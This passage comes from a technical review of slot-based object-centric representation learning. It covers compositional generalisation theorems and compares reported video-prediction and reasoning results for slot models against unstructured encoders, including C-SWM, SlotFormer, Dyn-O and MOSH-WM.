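Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, extended the argument to new combinations. Their training data must include every state of each object but not every combination of states. They also require an additive decoder, which draws one image from each slot and adds the images together:

f̂(z) = Σₖ φₖ(zₖ)

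Here f̂ is the learned decoder and φₖ is the network that draws slot k.

A small example shows why adding helps. Suppose a cube and a ball each have ten states, numbered 0 to 9, which makes 100 scenes. Suppose also that every image is a sum f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), where g and h are sets of ten images each. Then

f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0)

because the extra terms g(0) and h(0) cancel. The right-hand side uses only scenes in which at least one object is in state 0. There is one scene with both objects in state 0, nine with only the cube in another state and nine with only the ball in another state. These 19 scenes therefore fix the other 81. An additive decoder that reproduces the 19 and keeps the cube and ball in separate slots must draw the rest correctly, whereas an unrestricted decoder could fit the same 19 and output anything for the others.

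Which scenes the training set contains also matters. The ten scenes (0, 0), (1, 1), …, (9, 9) show every state of each object, but they don't determine the other 90. We could add some image d(a) to g(a) and subtract d(b) from h(b), which would leave those ten scenes unchanged but alter the others. Including the nine scenes (0, 1), (1, 2), …, (8, 9) brings the total to 19 again and solves the problem, because some pairs of scenes then differ in only one object.

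The sum fails when one object changes how another looks. The table shows the brightness of three pixels, with the cube in state 3 and the ball in state 7. The bare tabletop has brightness 0.2, the cube 0.9 and the ball 0.5. The cube's shadow halves the brightness of any surface it falls on.

| Pixel | f(0, 0) | f(3, 0) | f(0, 7) | Value from the sum | True f(3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the cube only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
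| Covered by both, ball in front | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| On the ball, in the cube's shadow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The shadow is the easier case to repair. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) notes that its similar theorems still apply if a known, reversible transformation turns the image into a sum. Taking logarithms turns the shadow's multiplication into addition, so the prediction becomes 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.25, which is correct. For the occluded pixel, the same calculation gives 2.25, a larger error than the plain sum produces.

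Lachapelle and colleagues tested extrapolation on images of two balls that moved up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. On images that did, the codes of a model with an additive decoder scored 89.5 out of 100 for agreement with the balls' true heights, against 73.7 for a model with an unrestricted decoder. In a second dataset, where the balls also moved sideways, the researchers removed every image with occlusion because an additive decoder cannot represent it.

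### Why the encoder can still fail

Wiedemer and colleagues prove that an additive decoder renders every new combination correctly if its slots match the objects on the training data and the true process f is compositional. In use, however, the encoder has to produce the slots from an image, and reconstruction training constrains it only on the training images. Given a new combination, such as the cube in state 3 with the ball in state 7, the encoder might output the right code for the cube and the wrong one for the ball, even though the decoder could have rendered the scene correctly from the right codes.

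Their remedy is a compositional consistency loss. The method encodes two training images, say one with the cube in state 3 and the ball in state 0, and another with the cube in state 0 and the ball in state 7. It then builds a new set of slots z′ by taking each slot at random from one image or the other, which can pair the cube in state 3 with the ball in state 7. The decoder draws this scene, the encoder e encodes the drawing, and the loss compares the result with the slots that produced it:

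L_cons = E‖e(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

Hungarian matching pairs the slots before the comparison. The decoder generates the new images, so the method doesn't need to get them from elsewhere. But if the decoder renders a new combination incorrectly, the encoder trains on an incorrect image.

The full theorem assumes that f is compositional and irreducible, and that the training states form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The decoder must be additive, and it must be compositional on the training data. Under these conditions, if the reconstruction and consistency losses are both zero, the slots match the objects in every combination.

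Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two simple shapes on a black background, without occlusion. The training images covered only a diagonal strip of the possible pairs of object states, so many pairs never occurred. As the theorem predicts, the slots of a small additive autoencoder matched the objects in new combinations best when both losses were lowest.

They then changed Slot Attention one step at a time. Its standard decoder isn't additive, because the softmax over the masks makes each slot's contribution depend on the other slots. The additive version gives each slot its own sigmoid mask. The last version also replaces the slots' random starting values with fixed ones. The table gives R² (1 is perfect) on new combinations. Every version scored 0.99 on both measures for the training combinations.

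| Version of Slot Attention | Match between slots and objects | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss and fixed starting values | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Standard Slot Attention lost accuracy on new combinations even in very simple images. Making the decoder additive barely helped until the encoder was also trained on recombined slots with a consistency loss. The comparison doesn't test that loss with the standard decoder, so it doesn't show how much additivity contributes to the later gains. It also includes no unstructured model, so it can't show whether slots improve generalisation.

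### Letting slots interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the assumption that objects do not interact. Their principle is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, while a reflection of the car in a window leaves both the car and the window intact.

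Complexity here means the order at which derivatives that mix slots become zero. In an additive decoder, every second derivative that mixes two slots is zero. The next level allows these to be non-zero but requires every third derivative that mixes slots to be zero. Such functions are a sum of separate images plus products of pairs of numbers from different slots. The theorems cover identifiability and generalisation to new combinations up to this level, and include the earlier results as special cases.

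In the ten-state example, suppose the cube is a lamp whose state is its brightness, and the ball's state is how pale it is. The light that the ball reflects is proportional to the product of the two, so

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c·a·b

where c is a fixed image. The original 19 scenes still determine g(a) and h(b) up to a constant, and one more scene with neither object in state 0 determines c. Allowing this interaction therefore raises the number of scenes needed from 19 to 20. Opaque occlusion is harder, because a sharp edge that sweeps across a pixel is not a product of this simple form.

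Enforcing the condition exactly is impractical for large networks, so Brady and colleagues approximated it by using a transformer decoder and penalising pixels that depended on several slots at once. On CLEVR6, which has scenes of up to six objects with shadows and reflections, their model scored 96.5% for grouping pixels by object, against 97.0% for Slot Attention with a decoder that renders slots separately. Their model could draw the reflection of one object in another, but Slot Attention's decoder could not. They did not test the model on new combinations.

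Their encoder was an ordinary transformer that output slots without using Slot Attention. The theory therefore supports separate codes and a restricted decoder, but it gives no reason to prefer Slot Attention over other ways of filling slots.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) extends identifiability to two cases that earlier theorems exclude. In the first, two balls are identical, so swapping them leaves the image unchanged. In the second, a small ball can disappear behind a large one. The guarantee for this second case excludes scenes where the small ball is fully hidden, because a single image doesn't show where it is.

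### Whether the model needs a decoder

C-SWM and some later world models have no decoder, so the theorems above don't apply to them. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) conclude that restrictions on an encoder could in principle give a similar guarantee, but that designers have no practical way to build them in.

A decoder takes slots as input, so a designer can forbid complex interactions between slots in advance, even for combinations that never occur in training. An encoder instead takes pixels, and images of possible scenes occupy only a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel arrays. The matching restriction on the encoder applies only along that surface, so enforcing it for new combinations would require knowing the surface's shape where there are no training images. Away from the surface, the encoder is almost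 unrestricted. Brady and colleagues prove that if the scene has d latent numbers and the image has at least d³ pixel values, the encoder's first and second derivatives at a point can take almost any values.

Their experiments used photorealistic images of animals, with encoders that output slots. Trained from scratch, all the encoders were at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. On new pairings of animal and background, two encoders trained with labels, one of which used Slot Attention, scored below 0.01%. An encoder trained without labels scored 7.9%. Accuracy on new pairings of animal and texture was between 53% and 65%.

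Accuracy was very different for new pairs of animals, between 96% and 99.9%. The animals in these images never hid one another, so each pixel depended on only one of them. An encoder can evidently generalise in this simple case without help from a decoder.

Large-scale pretraining also raised accuracy on new backgrounds and textures. Brady and colleagues got gains without extra data by using the decoder for replay and search. Replay trains the encoder on recombined slots, much as the consistency loss does. Search starts from the encoder's slots and adjusts them until the decoder's image matches the input. Replay couldn't help with textures because each slot held a whole animal, so recombining slots could not give an animal a new texture.

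A decoder is therefore one way to get compositional generalisation, though large amounts of data can partly replace it. Additive behaviour doesn't require slots either. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) proves that kernel models, which predict from similarities between inputs, reduce to a sum f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) on unseen pairs if their input codes have a suitable compositional structure. But this result assumes the codes already have that structure, while the identifiability theorems explain how a model could learn it from images.

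### Swapping objects in a dynamics model

Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, make a parallel argument about motion. They imagine a library of N objects, of which K appear in each scene. A permutation σ replaces objects with others from the library, for example turning every ball into a cone. A model is equivariant if replacing the objects and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then replacing them. The equivariance error measures the average departure from this:

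λ = E|T̂(s′ | s, a) − T̂(σs′ | σs, σa)|

T̂ is the probability that the model assigns to the next state s′, given state s and action a. If λ is zero, a correct prediction for a cube beside a ball carries over to a cube beside a cone.

One way to get zero error is to give every library object its own slot and apply shared networks to all of them. With 20 objects, the model then processes about 20², or 400, pairs. Zhao and colleagues prove that K slots are enough if the predictor treats all slots alike and the encoder correctly binds each object and its action to a slot. With five slots, the model processes only about 25 pairs. C-SWM's shared edge and node networks treat all slots alike by design, so the difficulty is in the binding.

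The experiments show how important binding is. Each scene had five shapes from a library of up to 30. The training data covered 100 scenes, while a library of 20 allows 15,504 sets of five. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true future state is always closer to the prediction than any other candidate state. The table gives the scores after five steps with a library of 20.

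| Model | Training sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|
| C-SWM with a slot for each library object | 100% | 99.9% |
| C-SWM with five slots and no learned action binding | 100% | 32.2% |
| HOWM, Zhao and colleagues' model with learned binding | 98.0% | 75.1% |
| One undivided network instead of shared ones | 41.5% | 11.2% |

The undivided network also did badly in training, so its low score on new sets isn't purely a failure to generalise. With a library of 30 objects, the version with a slot for each one exceeded the 10 GB memory limit, while HOWM scored 81.8% on new sets.

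A model that predicts that nothing ever moves has zero equivariance error, so a low error does not by itself make a model accurate. As with C-SWM, the argument relies on one transition rule for all objects, so it covers swaps between heavy and light objects only if the slots encode weight. Zhao and colleagues also assume a fixed number of objects that stay in the scene.

### Which assumptions video models satisfy

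Current video models satisfy the assumption about slot order much better than those about images.

| Assumption | Status in current video models |
|---|---|
| Each pixel depends on one object | False for videos with occlusion, cast shadows or reflections |
| The decoder adds independent images | Not satisfied: SAVi uses softmax masks, and VideoSAUR mixes slots before decoding |
| Slots have no spare capacity | Not enforced, and usually false |
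| The encoder trains on recombined slots | Not satisfied by SAVi, VideoSAUR, SlotContrast or SlotFormer |
| The predictor treats all slots alike | Satisfied by C-SWM and SlotFormer |
| Each object stays in one slot | Encouraged, but not guaranteed |
| Training covers every state of each object | Depends on the dataset |

The softmax is a deliberate compromise that gives up the additivity the proof needs so that one object can hide another, as ordinary video requires. Well inside an object, where one mask is close to 1, each pixel still depends almost entirely on one slot. Additivity fails most at edges and where objects overlap.

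Models that reconstruct pretrained features depart from the theory in another way. A vision transformer such as DINOv2 computes each patch's features from the whole image, so the features on the ball can change when the cube moves, even if the ball's pixels don't. Each feature the slot model has to reconstruct can therefore already depend on several objects.

Binding can fail when objects pass in front of one another. In a driving example in *iSEE* (2026), SlotContrast's slot for a car moves onto a cyclist who hides the car. A predictor that treats all slots alike would then add the cyclist's position to the car's history.

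Even if a model met every condition, the guarantee for images would cover only new arrangements of familiar object states. If the model has trained only on red cubes, a blue cube is a new state for a single slot, so the theorems do not apply. They don't cover scenes with extra objects either, because K is the same in training and testing.

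## The case for slots in practice: reported gains in video prediction and reasoning

Most video models don't meet the conditions of the theorems, so the practical case for slots depends on measured results. Much of that evidence comes from two models, C-SWM (2019) and SlotFormer (2022). Their scores are now dated, but newer papers still use some of the same datasets and often treat SlotFormer as the main baseline.

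A higher score for a slot model is good evidence for slots if the model it is compared with differs only in having no slots. Many reported gains come instead from comparing two slot models, or one model with and without rollouts, and these gains aren't necessarily evidence for slots.

### C-SWM and its ranking test (2019)

Kipf and colleagues tested C-SWM in five small worlds. In two grid worlds, one with flat shapes and one with 3D blocks, an agent pushed objects one square at a time. The other three were the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders and a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity. The agent chose its actions at random. Each grid world has about 6.4 million possible states, but the training data covered only 100,000 steps, so most test scenes were new arrangements of familiar objects.

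Because C-SWM has no decoder, the researchers scored its predictions in latent space, 1, 5 or 10 steps ahead. Each test ranks the codes of the true outcome and other states from closest to farthest from the prediction. Hits at rank 1, or H@1, is the share of tests in which the true outcome comes first. The mean reciprocal rank, which Zhao and colleagues also used, is the average of 1 divided by the true outcome's rank. If the true outcome came first in one test and fourth in another, H@1 would be 50% and the mean reciprocal rank 62.5%.

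Each model ranks states in its own code, so these scores don't measure how much of the scene the code describes. Leaving an unpredictable detail out of the code could raise a model's score.

The baselines were an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which also pushes its codes towards a fixed probability distribution. Both learned to represent the whole scene as one vector by reconstructing images, and an ordinary network then predicted the next vector. The table gives H@1 for the flat shapes and includes three versions of C-SWM that each lack one component.

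| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SWM | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| C-SWM without the graph network | 99.9% | 97.4% | 89.7% |
| C-SWM without separate object states | 54.5% | 34.4% | 24.1% |
| C-SWM without the contrastive loss | 49.9% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Autoencoder | 98.7% | 36.1% | 6.5% |
| Variational autoencoder | 94.2% | 14.1% | 1.4% |

C-SWM far outperforms the autoencoder at ten steps, but the two models differ in their codes, losses and predictors. The version of C-SWM without separate object states is a better test because it keeps the contrastive loss, and its fall to 24.1% is the paper's strongest evidence for slots. But removing the separate states also changes the predictor, because a graph network has no pairs of objects to process when there is only one state vector. Some of the deficit may also come from unstable training, since results for this version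 varied widely over four runs, with a standard error of 18 points at one step.

In C-SWM, the training objective mattered at least as much as the slots, since removing the contrastive loss hurt performance even more than removing the separate states. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* later found that C-SWM's scores also depend surprisingly heavily on how the wrong states used in the loss are chosen.

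C-SWM's advantage was much smaller outside the grid worlds. In the gravity simulation, the autoencoder scored 97.7% at five steps and C-SWM 97.2%, though C-SWM led by 75.5% to 67.9% at ten steps. On Pong, C-SWM did best with a single slot, which makes it an unstructured model. Its ten-step score was 11.5% with one slot, 9.5% with three and 5.3% with five. On Space Invaders, it scored higher with five slots (11.8%) than with one (6.0%). Saanum and colleagues later compared C-SWM with other unstructured models and found much less support for using slots.

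### SlotFormer's predicted videos (2022)

Wu and colleagues compared SlotFormer with four other video predictors on rollouts of 44 frames for OBJ3D and 42 for CLEVRER. PredRNN predicts frames from features of the whole image. VQFormer is SlotFormer with patch tokens in place of slots. SAVi-dyn has slots but a different predictor, and G-SWM represents objects separately, with stronger built-in assumptions about them.

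The table includes the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which rises as the squared pixel error falls. Higher PSNR and lower LPIPS are better.

| Model | OBJ3D PSNR | OBJ3D LPIPS | CLEVRER PSNR | CLEVRER LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer (slots) | 32.40 | 0.08 | 30.21 | 0.11 |
| SAVi-dyn (slots) | 32.94 | 0.12 | 29.77 | 0.19 |
| G-SWM (separate objects) | 31.43 | 0.10 | 28.42 | 0.16 |
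| VQFormer (patch tokens) | 30.71 | 0.11 | 26.80 | 0.18 |
| PredRNN (whole-image features) | 33.68 | 0.12 | 31.34 | 0.17 |

The comparison between SlotFormer and VQFormer is the closest test of slots against patches. SlotFormer did better on every measure, and Wu and colleagues observed that VQFormer's frames were sharp but its objects moved wrongly and changed colour. However, the models' encoders and decoders also differ. VQFormer's encoder replaces each patch's features with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which can discard detail, whereas slots can take any value. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this rounding from the effect of having no slots.

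PredRNN had the best PSNR on both datasets, but its objects were blurry, so Wu and colleagues consider PSNR a poor measure here. When a ball's path is hard to predict, a faint smear over the possible positions gives a lower squared error than a sharp ball in the wrong place. LPIPS penalises the smear, but not always the misplaced ball. Object masks would reveal errors in position, but PredRNN and VQFormer don't produce any, so Wu and colleagues could calculate mask scores only for the models that represent objects separately. Their evidence that SlotFormer predicts motion better than unstructured models therefore comes mostly from visual comparison of the predicted videos.

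SAVi-dyn's results make it harder to attribute the gain to slots. It uses slots, but it only matched PredRNN's LPIPS on OBJ3D and had the worst LPIPS of all the models on CLEVRER. The training method also mattered. With teacher forcing, SlotFormer's LPIPS on OBJ3D was barely better than VQFormer's.

### Rollouts as an aid to reasoning

Wu and colleagues also tested whether predicted slots help a model answer questions and solve puzzles. Both scores in each row of the table come from models with slots, so the comparison isolates the value of predicting the future. It doesn't show whether slots work better than patches.

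| Test | Slots without rollout | Slots with rollout |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, predictive questions | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| Physion, contact prediction | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| PHYRE, puzzle score out of 100 | 80.7 | 82.0 |

For CLEVRER, they used Aloe, a transformer from *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) that answers questions by processing the words of the question with object vectors from many frames. The original Aloe got these vectors from MONet, an object-centric network that predates Slot Attention. A version with an ordinary network in place of self-attention scored only between 9.9% and 45.4% on the four question types, so separate objects were not enough without a suitable way to relate them.

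Wu and colleagues gave Aloe slots from SAVi, then added slots predicted by SlotFormer for questions about what would happen next. The predicted slots raised accuracy from 87.3% to 93.3%. The model also beat a physics-engine method with a pretrained object detector, which scored 89.2%. The experiment did not test Aloe with patches. Nam and colleagues were still running Aloe on slots for CLEVRER questions in 2026.

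The gain on Physion was smaller. Rollouts closed only a fifth of the gap between SlotFormer and people, who scored 74.7%. This test did include an unstructured baseline, pDEIT-lstm, which predicts whole-frame features from a network pretrained on photographs. It scored 59.2% without rollouts and 60.0% with them. SlotFormer led by 7.1 points with rollouts, but it already led by 6 points without them. That 6-point lead could come from the slots, from training the encoder on Physion videos, or from a new readout network that Wu and colleagues designed for object-centric codes.

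PHYRE is a set of 2D physics puzzles in which the player places a red ball so that a green ball ends up touching a target object. SlotFormer simulated the results of many possible placements, and a classifier ranked them. Models score higher when they solve more puzzles in fewer attempts. SlotFormer scored 1.3 points more than slots from the first frame alone, but each score has an uncertainty of about one point, so the gain is hard to distinguish from noise. The best rival scored 86.2, but it used true object masks and a loss designed for the task, while SlotFormer worked from raw images.

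### Dyn-O and a closer patch baseline

In *Dyn-O* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a slot-based model of the same name on Procgen, a set of 2D video games with program-generated levels. Each model trained on a million steps from 200 levels of a game, then predicted 20 steps ahead in 500 new levels. They compared Dyn-O with DreamerV3, a leading world model with a code for the whole scene, and with a version of Dyn-O that used 196 patch vectors instead of 31 to 63 slots.

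The patch version is a much better control than VQFormer because it uses the same frozen image features and predictor as the slot version, and its vectors are the same length as the slots. Averaged over the games, LPIPS at the last step was 0.33 with slots, 0.41 with patches and 0.42 for DreamerV3 (lower is better). Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, was 361 with slots and 538 with patches (again, lower is better).

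The average hides large differences between games:

| Game | Slots | Patches | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Bigfish | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Coinrun | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Ninja | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dodgeball | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Caveflyer | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Starpilot accounted for more than half of the average gap between slots and patches. In Dodgeball the two performed almost equally, and in Caveflyer slots did worst.

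Unlike the patches, Dyn-O's slots were also trained with help from SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation model. Wang and colleagues used SAM2's masks to guide each slot to the patches that belonged to its object. They gradually withdrew the masks during training, so the finished encoder works without them. Across four games, the average FG-ARI was 0.51 for the encoder trained with masks and 0.33 for a version trained without them. Wang and colleagues didn't report rollouts for the version without masks, so the gain over patches could come from slots, from the object boundaries SAM2 supplied, or from both.

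Another object-centric model, Dreamweaver, did badly on the same games. Its LPIPS was 0.52 on Bigfish and 0.50 on Starpilot, worse than DreamerV3 on both. As with SAVi-dyn, describing objects separately didn't guarantee good predictions.

Slots were more useful for playing the games. Wang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a small network to choose actions. The average reward on Starpilot was 19.2 with slots and 8.8 with the original patch features. On Bigfish it was 7.7 with slots and 0.9 without. The difference on Coinrun was small, at 8.95 against 8.00. Each result averages only three runs, and the Bigfish score varied widely between them.

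### Adding motion to slots

Some newer gains come from giving a slot model more information about motion. *OCK* (Song, Kim and colleagues, ICCV 2025) argues that slots mostly capture appearance and that predictors using them can learn the wrong motion in complex scenes. Its model estimates each object's position with a separate convolutional network and calculates velocity and acceleration from how that position changes between frames. It then passes all three to the predictor with the slots.

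The better version of OCK reduced LPIPS from SlotFormer's 0.534 to 0.370 on MOVi-C, and from 0.714 to 0.220 on Waymo driving videos. These are large gains, but every model it was compared with also had separate object codes. The results therefore support adding motion to slots, but they don't show whether a patch model would do as well, particularly if it also had estimates of motion. Better images also didn't always come with more accurate object masks. On MOVi-E, OCK's predicted masks overlapped the true ones by only about 2%.

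*MOSH-WM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates each slot's position from where its mask lies in the frame, and uses the change in position between frames as a stand-in for momentum. A learned energy function then updates these positions and momenta in the way that energy governs motion in classical mechanics. The model processes the slots' appearance information separately and recombines it with the motion before decoding.

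On OBJ3D, MOSH-WM predicted 30 frames from six. Its LPIPS was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for SlotFormer, 0.120 for SAVi-dyn and 0.166 for PredRNN. Its average error in object position was 15% lower than SlotFormer's. MOSH-WM, SlotFormer and SAVi-dyn all used the same frozen SAVi encoder and decoder, so the improvement over the other slot models comes from how MOSH-WM predicts motion.

PredRNN, the only unstructured model in this comparison, complicates the result because its PSNR of 30.98 was almost equal to MOSH-WM's 31.02 and well above SlotFormer's 28.59. When Wang and colleagues removed MOSH-WM's physics component, its LPIPS rose to 0.167, about the same as PredRNN's, even though the slots were unchanged. On CLEVRER they compared MOSH-WM only with two other slot models, and its LPIPS was 0.319, against 0.374 for the better of those two. All these figures come from single training runs.

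### Particles, patches and slots

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes a closely matched patch baseline in its video results, but its own model represents a scene with particles rather than slots. Particles are short vectors with explicit entries for position, size, depth and transparency, plus a few for appearance. Each particle starts at one patch of the image and can move only within the surrounding region. If an object travels further, a neighbouring particle takes over describing it, so the model doesn't need one vector to follow an object for the whole video.

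The patch baseline has the same transformer design and parameter budget as the particle model, but uses longer vectors to compensate for the missing object structure. The table gives LPIPS for both models and for a slot-based model, which is SlotFormer or its extension OCVP on the first two datasets and PlaySlot on the others.

| Dataset | Particles | Patches | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ3D, simulated collisions | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.135 |
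| PHYRE, 2D puzzles | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.108 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.314 |
| Sketchy, a real robot arm | 0.070 | 0.113 | 0.275 |
| BAIR, a real robot arm | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.483 |

Particles and patches performed almost equally well on the two physics datasets and on BAIR, but particles were clearly better on Mario and Sketchy. Explicit object structure can therefore help when the rest of the model stays much the same. The benefit did not extend to slots here, since the slot models came last on every dataset.

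That ranking doesn't fairly measure the value of slots either. The last three datasets contain events that the first frames do not determine, such as a player's next move. For these events, the models infer a "latent action", a code for what changed between two frames. PlaySlot has one latent action for the whole scene, while the particle and patch models have one for every vector. Daniel and colleagues suggest this is probably why patches beat PlaySlot. The models in this test infer the actions from the real video, so having one per vector can also give them more information about the true future.

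### Why the gains are hard to credit to slots

The main criticism of this literature is that many papers compare slot models only with one another, or change the encoder, objective and predictor together. The OBJ3D results show how much the choice of rivals matters. Four papers report LPIPS for SlotFormer on this dataset:

| Paper | SlotFormer | Best unstructured rival | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
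| Wu and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.11 (patch tokens) | SlotFormer |
| Song and colleagues | 0.024 | None | 0.019 |
| Daniel and colleagues | 0.135 | 0.085 (patches) | 0.081 |
| Wang and colleagues, *MOSH-WM* | 0.114 | 0.166 (PredRNN) | 0.086 |

SlotFormer's score varies more than fivefold between papers, so comparing scores from different papers tells us little. Test conditions explain some of this variation. For example, the MOSH-WM experiments predict 30 frames at 64 × 64 pixels, while Daniel and colleagues predict 44 frames at 128 × 128.

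SlotFormer beats patch-based models in one paper and loses to them in another. The quality of the patch-based models probably matters more here than the test conditions, which cannot by themselves explain the difference because each paper tests all its models under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues took their patch tokens from a separately trained encoder with a codebook, whereas Daniel and colleagues trained their patch encoder together with the predictor. The slots differed too. Daniel and colleagues report that SAVi sometimes puts several objects in one slot, and that researchers may have to repeat training with identical settings to get a satisfactory result.

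Defenders of slots can reply that a perfectly matched comparison would be artificial, because MOSH-WM needs a mask for each object to calculate its position, and a patch grid doesn't supply one. They can argue that slots make a better predictor possible, so researchers should judge the system as a whole. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, but it doesn't establish that slots are necessary, because Daniel and colleagues' particles have explicit positions without slots. A fair test of whole systems would also put as much effort into the unstructured model, and PredRNN, a 2017 design, is a weak baseline for a 2026 model.

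## The case for unstructured encoders: object information without slots

Many comparisons that favour slots change the encoder, the training objective and the predictor at once. Saanum and colleagues removed the slots but kept the same training objective. Their unstructured model predicted object motion at least as accurately as the slot model, and a simple classifier could usually use its representation to identify which object had moved. Larger models without slots have since shown similar signs of object structure, but also some clear failures.

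### A slot model and its unstructured counterpart

The slot model in this study was C-SWM, which had far outperformed unstructured baselines in the grid worlds where it was first tested. Saanum and colleagues compared it with a Contrastive World Model (CWM), which encodes the whole frame as one vector of 50 numbers for the simpler datasets and 500 for the harder ones. Both models minimise the same contrastive loss, which pulls each prediction towards the encoding of the true next frame and pushes it away from that of some other frame.

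CWM's predictor is an ordinary network that takes the whole vector as input, while C-SWM's is a graph network that works on slots. When one frame isn't enough to predict the next, both models use a transformer over several past frames, which makes C-SWM resemble SlotFormer. CWM and C-SWM aren't perfectly matched, because C-SWM kept the encoder from its original paper and CWM used a different one.

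The researchers trained both models on five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Actions given | Steps predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | Blocks that an agent pushes around a grid | Yes | 10 |
| 3-body physics | Three bodies moving under gravity | No | 10 |
| Multi-dSprites | Four flat shapes that move, turn and change size at random | Yes | 10 |
| MOVi (simple) | 14,000 videos of the same five cubes colliding | No | 3 |
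| MOVi-A | Almost 10,000 videos with varying numbers, shapes, masses and friction | No | 3 |

They also trained on smaller portions of each dataset to see how the amount of data affected the results. To test a model, they ran a rollout on an unseen trajectory and compared the predicted final code with the codes of 1,000 real final frames. The prediction counted as correct only if the true final frame's code was the nearest of the 1,000, so random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

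CWM matched or beat C-SWM on all five datasets, and accuracy generally rose with more training data. Saanum and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need slots to learn how objects move, or to predict the motion of familiar objects in new arrangements.

On new arrangements of objects in the two MOVi datasets, Slot Attention reconstructed images slightly better, as measured by LPIPS, than two unstructured autoencoders. One autoencoder reconstructed the current frame and the other predicted the next. Both came close to Slot Attention's score as the training data grew.

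### Telling which object moved

A model might predict a scene well without representing its objects separately. To check for this, Saanum and colleagues made pairs of frames that differed in only one object. They measured how much each unit of the trained encoder's code changed between the two frames, ignoring the sign:

|Δ| = |e(xₜ) − e(xₜ₊₁)|

They then trained a linear classifier to identify the changed object from |Δ|, and tested it on new pairs. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the units for each object and picks the object with the highest total. It can do little processing of its own, so high accuracy means the code itself separates the objects, a property called linear separability.

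Objects can be linearly separable even if every unit responds to all of them. Suppose that changing object A shifts two units by (0.2, 0.9), and changing object B shifts them by (0.9, 0.2). Subtracting the first number from the second gives 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, so the sign shows which object changed. If A changed half as much, shifting the units by (0.1, 0.45), the result would still be positive. The code is still entangled, because both units respond to both objects. In an ideal slot code, the shifts would be more like (0, 1) and (1, 0).

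The test changes only one object at a time, whereas most videos show several objects moving together. If A and B both changed and their shifts added up to (1.1, 1.1), the subtraction would give 0. Both changes could still be recovered from the code, because only one full change to each object produces that total, but a predictor would have to infer them together. In a real network, the shifts may not simply add.

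With the largest training sets, the classifier was nearly 100% accurate on CWM's codes for the cubes and 3-body physics, and about 70% accurate on the other three datasets. Guessing would score about 25% with four sprites and 20% with five cubes. On codes from networks with random weights, the classifier did only slightly better than chance, so the separation came mostly from training.

Predicting the next state was crucial. A contrastive model that learned only to match each frame with an altered copy of itself stayed close to chance. The alterations might explain part of this gap. If they included small image shifts, for instance, training would have encouraged the model to ignore the movements that the test measures. But the autoencoders, which had no such alterations, showed a similar pattern. Separability increased steadily with more data on four of the five datasets for the autoencoder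 that predicted the next frame, but on only one for the autoencoder that reconstructed the current frame.

Models that separated objects better didn't always perform better. On the MOVi datasets, the autoencoder that reconstructed the current frame separated objects much less well than the one that predicted the next frame, but it produced better images of new arrangements. Separability therefore shows what information is easy to read from a code, not how well the model generalises.

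The researchers also froze CWM's encoder after training it on the cubes and attached a decoder of the kind used in Slot Attention, which draws each slot separately. The decoder learned to reconstruct the scenes accurately and drew each cube on its own. CWM's single vector therefore contained enough information to recover separate objects, at least in this simple world. This doesn't show that CWM had organised its code into slots, because the decoder supplied the slot structure.

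### The same action on different objects

An unstructured code might also have an advantage over slots. Saanum and colleagues suggest that a model with a shared code can use what it has learned about one object's motion to predict another's. They looked for signs of this in 300 pairs of frames from the cubes and Multi-dSprites datasets, where a known action changed a single object. For every two frame pairs, they calculated the cosine similarity between the absolute changes in the code's units, |Δ|. The similarity is 1 if both changes affect the units in the same proportions and 0 if they affect entirely different units.

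Suppose an agent pushes a red cube upwards, and later a blue one. A code with separate slots might change by (1, 0) for the red cube and (0, 1) for the blue one, with a similarity of 0. A shared code might have one unit for upward movement and one for each cube, so the changes could be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.64. The first unit makes the two changes similar, and the other two still identify which cube moved.

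In C-SWM, changes to the same object were much more alike than changes caused by the same action. In CWM, these two similarities were much closer, although its objects remained separable. Saanum and colleagues argue that the smaller gap may help a model generalise, because what it learns about pushing or rotating one object would partly apply to the others.

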